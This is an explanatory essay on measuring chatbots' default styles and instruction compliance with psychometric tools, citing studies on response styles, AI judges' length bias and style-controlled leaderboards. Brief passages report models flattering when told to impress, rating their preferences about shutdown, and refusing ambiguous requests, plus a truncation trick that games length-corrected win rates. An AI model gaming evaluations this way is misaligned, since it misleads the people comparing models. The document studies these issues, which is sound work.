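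Opposite requests provide better evidence than requests in one direction, for the same reason that reverse-keyed items help in questionnaires. Suppose a chatbot is told "no lists" in some conversations and "use a list" in others. A preference for lists makes it less likely to obey the first request and more likely to obey the second. If θ is its general tendency to follow instructions and η is its preference for lists, the chance of obeying depends on θ − η in the first case and θ + η in the second.

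| Chatbot | Compliance θ | Preference for lists η | Obeys "no lists" | Obeys "use a list" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 50% | 98% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A test that only banned lists would give both chatbots the same score. Testing both requests shows that A responds to instructions but has a strong default toward lists, while B uses lists half the time regardless of what the user asks for.

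This works for habits that lean in one direction. For a pull toward a default length, researchers also have to record whether each answer missed the requested length in the direction of the default.

### One style or several?

A chatbot that keeps its default length may also keep its default formatting. This could reflect one general tendency to keep defaults or two separate tendencies. Survey researchers have a similar question about extreme and midpoint response styles, which could be opposite ends of one dimension or two different tendencies.

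Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025), in *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, tested how well standard methods can identify the number of response style dimensions in questionnaire data. They simulated questionnaires of 10 or 20 items with 250, 500 or 1,000 respondents, who had no response style, one style dimension or two. They then fitted a model of each kind to every dataset and used two common criteria, the AIC and the BIC, to choose among them. Both criteria favor a good fit and penalize extra parameters, but the BIC's penalty is larger.

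| True number of style dimensions | AIC correct | BIC correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| One | about 99% | about 100% |
| Two | 92–94% | 64–69% |

With two dimensions, the BIC's accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the conditions, and the AIC's from 20% to 100%. Both did worst when the styles were weak and negatively correlated, and in those cases more respondents and items often didn't solve the problem. The BIC tended to choose a model that was too simple.

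Schoenmakers and colleagues also analyzed 28,925 Spanish students' answers to questions about assertiveness and curiosity. Both the AIC and the BIC favored two style dimensions in the full data. In smaller samples of 250 to 1,000 of the students, the AIC generally favored two dimensions more often than the BIC. The researchers consider 20 items and about 500 respondents enough for most purposes.

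The simulation didn't test whether a response style can be separated from a trait that correlates with it. That could be the harder problem for chatbots, since those that favor their defaults may also follow instructions poorly. Default style and instruction-following ability would then be negatively correlated, like the two styles that the criteria often failed to separate.

### Too few chatbots

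Five hundred chatbots would be a very large sample. Meyer and colleagues had 56, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which applied these methods to more than 5,000 safety benchmark questions, used answers from 192 language models. Both samples are smaller than the smallest one in the simulation. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which researchers designed the standard methods.

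In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) simulated tests with 25 to 1,000 respondents and 25 to 1,000 items. Uncertainty about an item's difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of respondents, while uncertainty about a respondent's ability fell with the square root of the number of items. Halving the uncertainty about how hard "no lists" is to follow would therefore take about four times as many chatbots. Adding requests would mainly improve the estimates of each chatbot's ability.

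The added requests also have to provide new information. Item response models assume that once ability is taken into account, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this assumption can fail even for a language model with no memory between questions, because two items may depend on the same additional factor. "No lists", "no bullet points" and "no numbered steps" probably depend on one formatting habit, so together they provide less information than three unrelated requests. Requests that every chatbot obeys don't help either, because they don't reveal differences between chatbots.

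Many chatbots are related to each other. Takayama and Shimizu analyzed 6,544 entries from two public leaderboards, but caution that the entries are not independently developed model families. On questions about government and politics, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Chatbots built on the same base model may similarly share a default style.

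A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this can matter. If n respondents come in groups of m, and the correlation within groups is ρ, they provide about as much information about an average as this many independent respondents:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 200 chatbots in ten families of 20, and a correlation of 0.5 within families, the result is about 19.

The same formula shows how little repeated runs add to a sample. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* collected 105 responses per statement from each of six chatbots and counted them as a sample of 630, to meet a rule of thumb of five respondents per item. If runs of the same chatbot correlated at 0.9, those 630 would be equivalent to fewer than seven independent respondents. Standard errors that treated them as independent would be almost ten times too small for conclusions about chatbots in general.

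Other studies enlarge their samples by changing the prompt. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) counts each combination of a model and a test condition as a respondent, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses personas played by a model. These respondents may differ from one another more than repeated runs do, but results from one chatbot's personas still describe only that chatbot.

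Repeated runs are still useful if the analysis assigns them all to the same chatbot. Takayama and Shimizu's model can estimate one ability from the number of successes in several attempts. More precise answers also help. In simulations that started with 100 respondents whose answers were simply right or wrong, adding 50 that reported the probability they gave to the right answer improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 of the original kind.

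With thirty chatbots, a researcher may not need a full item response model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė described response styles in their survey with simple indices, such as the share of extreme answers. For style requests, a researcher could give every chatbot the same pairs of opposite requests and convert the success rates to log-odds. If the two requests in a pair are about equally difficult, the average of their log-odds is an estimate of compliance, and half the difference is an estimate of the preference for the default. An item response model becomes more useful when chatbots have received different requests, or when some requests are much harder than their opposites.

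## Whether a style score holds across tasks, runs and judges

Suppose a chatbot uses numbered lists in 18 of 20 answers about cooking. It may have a habit of writing lists, or it may use them because recipes have steps. Asking the same 20 questions again would probably give nearly the same count, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right. A response style doesn't depend on content, so a habit of writing lists should also show up when users ask about divorce law or the causes of the First World War. If it doesn't, the high score is a result of asking about cooking.

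### The dispute over response styles

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer concluded that response styles in people are a myth. *Response Styles in Consumer Research* (Weijters, 2006) summarizes his argument. People who agreed with many statements on one occasion did so again on the next, and researchers had treated this as proof of a response style. But they had used the same or related statements both times, and people whose opinions haven't changed will give the same answers. Most of the retests that Weijters reviewed repeated the same questionnaire one to four weeks later.

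Rorer also pointed out that people can sensibly agree with a statement and its supposed opposite. Someone may enjoy parties and also evenings alone, so agreeing with both statements is weak evidence of acquiescence.

Other researchers struggled to identify what measures of the same style had in common. Stricker (1962), in *Acquiescence and Social Desirability Response Sets, Item Characteristics, and Conformity*, tested whether acquiescence and socially desirable answering were forms of conformity and found that they mostly did not behave that way. Damarin and Messick (1965), in *Response Styles as Personality Variables*, reviewed the correlations among measures of the same style and concluded that they reflected more than one personality characteristic.

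To answer Rorer, researchers had to use different statements each time. Weijters did this with members of a Belgian online panel. The first questionnaire had 52 statements, drawn at random from different scales in a handbook of marketing research. A year later, the same people rated 112 new randomly drawn statements, and 604 people gave usable answers both times. Those who agreed unusually often in both years could not simply have been repeating their opinions.

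Weijters then estimated that a lasting tendency accounted for 49% of the variation in acquiescence on a given occasion, 44% in disacquiescence, 58% in extreme style and 57% in midpoint style. Age, education and sex explained less than a tenth of the lasting variation. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert later published the study as *The Stability of Individual Response Styles* (2010).

*The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used random sets of items from a German panel study and found that lasting tendencies explained 49% to 59% of the variation. Weijters found about the same share over one year, which suggests that part of a person's style changes quickly and the rest hardly changes.

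Rorer was right about the early evidence but wrong to call response styles a myth. But only about half of the style people show on one occasion lasts, so a single sitting is a poor basis for describing a person's style.

Styles also vary a little within a sitting. *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires* reports that both styles are largely consistent throughout a questionnaire, but that each part also resembles the part just before it. Chatbots can also imitate their own earlier replies, so a test that puts all its tasks in one conversation could make a chatbot's style look more consistent than it is. Using a new conversation for each task avoids this.

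### Measuring style on unrelated items

Weijters used a version of what psychologists call the method of representative indicators. The researcher draws statements at random from a large stock, so that they have little content in common, and divides them into several sets, then calculates a simple index for each set, such as the share of answers at the ends of the scale. Whatever a person's indices have in common across the sets is probably style. Zhang and Wang used sixty nearly unrelated items with German students in much the same way.

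Some earlier psychologists had tried to remove question content altogether. Weijters describes a 1961 test in which people were asked to read the experimenter's mind and agree or disagree with the questions they found there, while the experimenter repeatedly counted from one to ten. Weijters objects that such a test measures how people guess, which may have little to do with how they answer real questions.

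A chatbot's replies to empty prompts can be a poor guide to its style on other tasks. In the YapBench tests, GPT-5.2 added far more padding to its replies to nearly empty messages, such as a row of dots, than to its code.

Adapting the random method to style requests is still a proposal. A researcher could draw tasks at random from a large collection of real conversations, add "no lists" to each task, and divide them into sets. If the same chatbots keep using lists in every set, the habit doesn't depend on the subject.

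Unlike a questionnaire item, a task can give a chatbot a good reason to use a certain style. A recipe calls for steps, whereas a statement about shopping gives no reason to answer 5 rather than 4. Every chatbot should therefore get the same tasks, so that the tasks can't explain differences between chatbots. The results also apply only to collections of conversations like the one the tasks came from. If most of those conversations are about programming, the test mainly measures style in answers about programming.

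### Dividing up the variation

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, can be used to calculate how many tasks a test needs for reliable scores. It treats a score as one draw from all the scores that other tasks, wordings, runs or judges could have produced. The researcher first estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation in scores, then calculates how reliable a larger or differently arranged test would be.

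In a simple design, every chatbot does the same tasks several times. Each score is then a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + chatbot + task + (chatbot × task) + run

The chatbot part is the general habit the researcher wants to measure. The task part is how much a task encourages the feature in every chatbot. The chatbot × task part is how a particular chatbot responds to a particular task, such as using lists only for recipes. The run part is what changes when the same chatbot repeats the same task.

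The variance of each part is its variance component. With n_T tasks and n_R runs of each, the generalizability coefficient is:

G = σ²_C / (σ²_C + σ²_CT / n_T + σ²_R / (n_T × n_R))

Here σ²_C, σ²_CT and σ²_R are the variance components for chatbots, chatbot × task and runs, respectively. G is the share of the variation between chatbots' average scores that comes from their general habits. Researchers often want G to be at least 0.7 for research and 0.8 for decisions about an individual case. The formula omits the task component because it raises or lowers every chatbot's score equally, which doesn't affect how they compare.

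Suppose each score is the number of bullet points that remain after the user asks for none, and the three components are 4, 12 and 8. The researcher can collect only 20 answers from each chatbot. The table shows four ways to allocate them.

| Tasks | Runs of each task | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.80 |

More runs reduce only the last term, while more tasks reduce both error terms. Repeating one task 20 times is therefore the worst choice and measures a chatbot's general style poorly, even though the results would look very consistent. If the researcher cared only about that one task, the chatbot × task term would count as a real difference between chatbots, and G would be (4 + 12) / (4 + 12 + 8/20), or 0.98. The same 20 answers would then be an excellent measure, which may be all that a company using a chatbot for a single purpose needs.

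If judges disagree about which chatbots are friendlier, the denominator gains another term, the chatbot × judge component divided by the number of judges. If that component is 2 and there is one judge, G for the 20 tasks falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Adding tasks can't raise G above 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, so the researcher needs more judges to go higher. Different wordings of a request add a term in the same way.

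G is suitable for comparing chatbots, but a claim such as "this chatbot leaves two bullet points per answer" also depends on which tasks the researcher chose. For such claims, the task component divided by the number of tasks also counts as error. If the task component is 10 in the example, reliability with 20 tasks and no judges is 0.73 instead of 0.80. Claims about style persistence are usually of this kind. They also compare an answer with the chatbot's default answer on the same task, so variation between runs adds error to both sides of the comparison.

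Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates AI models judging 120 short texts by language learners. Repeated runs of one judge with one prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability coefficient G for a single rating was 0.74 when Kishore counted differences between prompts and between judges as error. Running the same judge five times raised G to 0.78, while collecting four ratings, from two judges using two prompts each, raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so these results illustrate the method and don't show how reliable real AI judges are.

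### When the instrument matters more than the model

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) applied the theory to real answers. AI welfare researchers ask models what they prefer, such as whether they would accept being shut down. Their findings disagree, but they had used different models, outcomes and ways of asking. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the way of asking, which the paper calls the instrument.

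Eight models answered about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and repetitive work. Hung used five instruments, five times each:

- a choice between two outcomes
- an offer of points for accepting an outcome whose severity increases in numbers
- the same kind of offer with the severity in words
- a request for an exchange rate between outcomes
- a request that the model predict its own choice

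Hung then compared how the models ordered the 15 outcomes. Excluding differences between runs, 87.6% of the variation between models' orderings changed with the instrument, and 12.4% held across all five instruments. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the same calculation attributed an average of 27.8% to the instrument, so the method alone can't explain the result.

The formula for G applies here with instruments in place of tasks:

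0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.35

With one instrument and one run, G would be 0.05. Hung calculates that a study with five runs would need about 38 instruments to reach a G of 0.80.

These figures cover only five of the eight models. Hung excluded the other three, including Claude Opus 4.8, because too many of their answers were unusable. The instruments may also measure different things. The two offers of points gave similar orderings (a correlation of 0.86), but the choice between two outcomes and the offer in words gave somewhat opposite orderings (−0.29). An average of 38 such instruments might therefore be reliable but have no clear meaning.

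The 87.6% figure also doesn't apply to response styles. Because the instruments use different scales, Hung standardized each model's answers within each instrument. This removes any general tendency of a model, such as accepting almost everything, and a response style is such a tendency. The result is a reason not to rely on one instrument, but it doesn't show how unstable default styles are.

Safety tests have a similar problem. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that models scored 19.6 percentage points better on a sycophancy test when the same items were open-ended instead of multiple choice. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge rated the open-ended ones. Gringras also estimated G, a measure of reliability, at 0.25 across six models and four safety benchmarks, but with so few models the estimate is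 very imprecise (95% interval 0 to 0.88).

Small changes in wording can also matter. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small open models answer personality questionnaires as five characters. They also varied parts of the prompt without changing its meaning, for example by labeling the answers A to E instead of 1 to 5. On many items, these changes together affected the answers more than the choice of character. The labels and the task instructions usually mattered more than the wording of the item.

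Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* that just reordering the questions changed models' personality scores, even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. Default styles may be steadier, since a request for 50 words has no answer labels or list of questions to reorder. But rewording requests for an exact word count changed compliance considerably in tests by Zhan and colleagues, so researchers should include several wordings of each request.

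### Asking chatbots about their own style

The easiest way to measure a chatbot's style would be to ask the chatbot. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested how well this works. Earlier tests used human personality questionnaires, which may not describe how chatbots differ. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, so that a higher rating meant a lower score. The other 60 described a situation with four possible reactions. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

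Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups statements that the same models tend to rate highly, and found five factors. To compare the factors with behavior, Contreras gave every model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. The requests gave the models a chance to show each kind of behavior without asking for it, so the study measured default styles, not overrides. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers, and three AI judges rated all 2,500, except that each judge skipped answers from its own developer's models.

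The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Typical behavior at the high end | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
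| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The models' self-reports correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and AI judges agreed much better with each other, at 0.51, so the models differed in ways readers could notice.

Guardedness shows the clearest mismatch between questionnaire scores and human ratings, because people rated it more reliably than any other factor. Claude Opus 4.6 scored as one of the least guarded models on the questionnaire, but people rated its behavior as slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly less guarded than average on the questionnaire, but people rated it far more guarded than average.

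Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.70), but correcting for noise in both measures raises it to 0.71. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), but the items in this factor are mostly about preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help. Self-report predicted the number of such offers somewhat better (0.35). The factor also depended heavily on OpenAI's four models, and its items grouped quite differently without them.

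The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. Its five factors appeared in both halves of the data, and models' scores on them hardly changed between runs (correlations of at least 0.965). But models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the described situations (average correlation −0.07), though both covered the same kinds of behavior. The high consistency therefore applied to only one format, just as the 20 runs covered only a single task. Some of it may also come from a general tendency to agree, which made models look consistent in the questionnaires that Meyer and colleagues studied. The verbosity and boldness factors kept few of the reverse-keyed items that could have revealed this.

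Contreras suggests that post-training may shape how models describe themselves without making the description match their behavior. Alternatively, a questionnaire may elicit different habits than an ordinary conversation does, whatever its questions are about. Twenty requests are also a small sample of behavior, so some real agreement could have gone undetected. Under any of these explanations, the questionnaire would not be a good substitute for reading the answers.

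### AI judges and length

Contreras also compared the verbosity ratings with the length of the answers. AI judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's at 0.44. Other research has found that AI judges favor long texts, and these figures suggest that they also confuse length with verbosity, even though a long answer isn't verbose if the question needs that length.

However, much of the gap could be noise in the human ratings. Each model's score came from a median of only 37 ratings, and the reliability of the verbosity scores was 0.31. That reliability limits their correlation with any other measure to about 0.56, its square root. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.44 by 0.56 to correct for the noise gives 0.79, which is not far below the AI judges' figure. People may therefore rely on length almost as much as AI judges do.

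More ratings would help settle this. Raising the reliability from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or more than 300 per model, by a standard formula for lengthening tests.

More worryingly, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it came from a single test that wasn't corrected for the study's other comparisons, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a developer who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire predicts what users notice. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the link between self-report and the judges' ratings, so correcting for length, as developers already do with judges' win rates, probably wouldn't solve the problem.

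Using several judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings by having every AI judge give longer texts extra credit. The combined AI ratings had a G of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with human ratings, and neither figure revealed the bias. It appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human ratings from the AI ratings and found that the difference grew with text length. Researchers who use AI judges to measure style could run the same check on a sample of answers that people have also rated.

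### Choosing a measure for each feature

A program can measure length and count lists, headings and dashes directly, which removes disagreement between judges and costs almost nothing. An AI judge whose verbosity ratings correlate at 0.87 with word count adds little to the word count. Researchers still need to test many kinds of tasks, because even a perfect count of the bullet points in 20 recipes measures only how much the chatbot uses them in recipes.

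Counting words or phrases works badly when the feature depends on meaning. Contreras counted phrases that signal a refusal, but people tended to rate models that used more of them as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras did not interpret the count. Gringras found that identifying refusals by keywords would have changed the conclusion in four of five cases, sometimes reversing it. Counts of hedging words are likely to be misleading too.

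Human ratings are the better standard for tone and hedging, but only when enough of them are averaged, because individual raters in the Contreras study agreed only modestly about the same answer. AI judges can rate the answers that people have no time to read, but researchers have to validate them separately for each feature. Their agreement with people in that study ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. The judge in the default lock-in study also judged empathy much better than humanlike qualities.

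A chatbot's description of its own style is not a good measure of any of these features. Self-reported verbosity came closest to what people noticed, but counting words measures answer length directly.

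## Correcting comparisons for differences in style

Statistically correcting a model's score for style doesn't change how the model writes. A chatbot that wins votes partly because it uses a lot of bold text will score lower after the correction, but it will use just as much bold text as before. Corrections still matter, because developers and customers choose models by their scores, and scores that reward padding encourage more of it.

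Survey researchers have long needed to compare people who use a rating scale differently. They can do this with style factors in item response models, but simpler methods exist.

### Centering and regression

Centering subtracts a person's average answer from each of their answers. If one person answers three questions with 5, 4 and 3 and another with 4, 3 and 2, both end up with 1, 0 and −1. This removes a habit of answering a point too high, provided the two people would have had the same average without it. That is a reasonable assumption for a large set of unrelated questions, but if all three questions are about worry, the first person may worry more, and centering would hide that difference.

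Centering can also create correlations that weren't in the original scores. A person's centered scores always add up to zero, so a higher score on one trait lowers the others. With five unrelated traits that vary equally, centering produces a correlation of −0.25 between every pair. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* warns that scores with a fixed total don't allow valid comparisons between respondents.

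Centering an AI judge's ratings has similar problems. It removes the judge's general leniency if all the judges rated the same answers. But if one judge happened to rate better answers than the others did, centering also removes some of the difference in quality between those answers and the rest.

Regression uses a separate measure of style, such as how often a person chooses the ends of the scale on unrelated items. The researcher fits a line that predicts the trait score from this index and keeps only what the line doesn't predict:

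corrected score = score − slope × (style index − average style index)

Regressing the score on the index assumes that everything they share is error. But confident students may choose the ends of the scale more often because they hold firmer views, in which case regression removes some of their real confidence. The corrected scores can't show whether this has happened, because their correlation with the index is exactly zero either way.

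Correcting for response style is sometimes hardly worthwhile. Plieninger (2016), in *Mountain or Molehill?*, simulated questionnaires contaminated by acquiescence and extreme style. Ignoring the style could cause substantial bias when it correlated with the trait, but otherwise usually did little harm, especially if the style was extreme responding or the questionnaire had enough reverse-keyed items to control acquiescence. The assumption behind regression holds best when style and trait are unrelated, which is also when a correction matters least.

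### Anchoring vignettes

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked respondents how much say they had in government, then asked the same question about invented people in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. "Moses" lacks clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. "Alison" also lacks clean water, but she and her neighbors support a candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how people rate Moses and Alison show differences in how they use the scale.

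If a person's answers shift and stretch the true levels in a consistent way, two vignettes are enough for a correction. Set Moses's level at 0 and Alison's at 1. For someone who rates themselves y, Moses z₁ and Alison z₂:

level = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Subtracting z₁ cancels the shift, and dividing by z₂ − z₁ cancels the stretch. Three people might answer like this on a scale from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say):

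| Respondent | Self | Moses | Alison | Corrected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 5 | (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.50 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 4 | (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67 |
| Chloe | 4 | 1 | 5 | (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 |

Ana and Chloe both gave themselves a 4, but Ana gave even Moses a 3, so her 4 indicates less influence than Chloe's. Ana also ranks below Ben, even though he gave himself a lower number.

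King and colleagues used five vignettes with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office. The order reversed when the researchers recorded only where each person's self-rating fell among their ratings of the vignettes. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

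The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the invented people. This fails if people who feel inferior set a higher bar for their own "a lot of say" than for Alison's. The correction also assumes that everyone understands the vignettes the same way, which fails if some respondents think of elections and others of personal connections. *Slipping anchor?* tested both assumptions on English survey data about mobility and cognitive functioning. A strict test rejected the first assumption for both topics, although a weaker test did not reject it for cognitive functioning. For both topics, the data also failed a necessary condition for the second assumption.

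A proposed way to correct AI judges is to have every judge rate the same few vignettes, ranging from very dry to very playful, along with the chatbots' answers. This would work only if each judge used the scale the same way for both. The vignettes should also vary in length, because if they are all short, the correction will miss any extra credit a judge gives for length.

### Changing the question

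A researcher can also change the question so that a bias has less effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* did this for answers that flatter the respondent. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, responded to 60 personality statements while playing 50 characters with known traits. They did so once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

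When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress moved all five personality traits in the flattering direction in every model. The researchers then put the statements into 30 pairs that were about equally flattering. For example, they paired accepting people as they are with enjoying new ideas. The models had to say which statement described the character better and by how much, so they couldn't fully claim both virtues. The shift became much smaller in most models, often close to zero, but remained noticeable in some.

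With the pairs, the estimated traits also matched the characters' true traits less closely, though the correlation mostly stayed at 0.5 or higher. Some of this loss of accuracy may come from collecting 30 answers instead of 60. The researchers had also asked for the flattery, so the smaller shift shows that the pairs made that instruction harder to carry out, but not how well they reduce flattery that nobody requested.

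### Length-controlled win rates

People and AI judges usually compare chatbots by picking the better of two answers. Researchers have mostly used regression to correct these choices for differences in style, adding the style difference between the two answers to the model that predicts which one wins.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected for answer length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The length of the answers could greatly change the win rate. The baseline model scored 50% against itself by definition, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information.

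The correction splits the log-odds of winning into three parts:

log-odds = model difference + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction effect

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is linked to winning. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The instruction effect accounts for some tasks being harder for one model than for the other. Setting the length difference to zero gives the win rate the formula predicts for answers of equal length. For example, if length contributes 0.6 and the other parts add up to 0.2, the raw win rate is 69% and the corrected one is 55%.

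After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% when told to be detailed and 41.9% when told to be concise. The AI judge's ranking of 38 models also agreed better with one based on people's votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be chance (p = 0.07). People may also favor long answers, so the closer agreement doesn't show that the correction removed all the bias. It fits the simpler explanation that the AI judge favored length more than people did.

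The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave only the best ones intact, so that the formula attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Restraining the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### Style control in public votes

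Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that turns the votes into a ranking:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)))

Here β is a model's strength, and each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature. The features were length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. Without the γ and d terms, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

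The researchers divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the formula has included similar terms for other biases since May 2026. They correct some votes for the advantage of answers on the left, and of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. But a correction may not suit every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena turned style control off by default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

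In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,113 votes on 116 models from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. For evenly matched models, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%.

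The table shows the change in odds for each feature, first when it was the only one in the formula and then when all five were included.

| Feature | Alone | With the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

When a researcher tests one feature alone, its estimated effect includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. When the researcher tests several features together, the estimate for each depends on which others are included. Adding length and several measures of language reduced the figure for bold text to 11.0% and left lists with no significant link to winning. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn that the features' effects can't be cleanly separated using the votes, and that neither column shows a feature's own effect.

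The link between bold text and votes was also weaker in longer conversations. One standard deviation more bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the user had sent only one message before voting, but 7.4% higher odds after two or more. Users decide for themselves whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make them care less about formatting. But using the same coefficient for every vote will probably overcorrect in some conversations and undercorrect in others.

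Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and a Mistral Large model fell 33, but the adjusted rankings didn't match tests of ability any better. Among 38 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

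### When a correction removes quality

A long answer may win a comparison because it contains something the user needed. Correcting for length then also removes some of the effect of quality.

Suppose two chatbots are equally good, except that one gives longer answers with extra material. The extra material raises that chatbot's log-odds of winning a vote by 0.6, with 0.4 coming from useful detail and 0.2 from voters' taste for long answers, so it wins 65% of the votes. Correcting only for taste would lower this to 60%, but the usual correction removes the whole 0.6 and lowers it to 50%. The votes alone aren't enough to work out how much of the 0.6 comes from each source.

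Some of the compar:IA results suggest that content matters. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This would make sense if short answers often leave out something useful, while long ones rarely do.

Models that used more formatting also tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. A simple regression of the ratings on formatting would therefore remove 36% of the variation in ratings between models. Voters may have rewarded the formatting itself, or better models may organize their answers better.

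An experiment that varies only the style and keeps the content fixed could distinguish these explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this on a small scale with controlled pairs. People usually rejected the padding, so overcorrecting for length is probably a bigger risk with people's votes than with the choices of an AI judge that likes padding. But people strongly preferred the lists, so whether to correct for lists depends on whether easier reading counts as part of quality.

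### Giving credit for obeying a request

Suppose a user asks for at most 50 words, and chatbot A writes 45 while chatbot B writes 200. A length correction estimates which chatbot would win if the answers were equally long, so it removes the difference the user cared about. It would make the same adjustment if the user had asked for a full essay. Centering, regression on a style index and vignettes don't give A credit for staying within the limit either, because none of them takes the request into account.

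To reward obedience, the formula needs a term for it:

log-odds of A beating B = β_A − β_B + γ(L_A − L_B) + δ(M_B − M_A)

L is the length of an answer, and M is how far the answer misses the request. M is 0 if the answer obeys the request or if there was no request. A positive δ favors the answer that comes closer to the request. To calculate the corrected win rate, the researcher sets the difference in length to zero but keeps the actual values of M.

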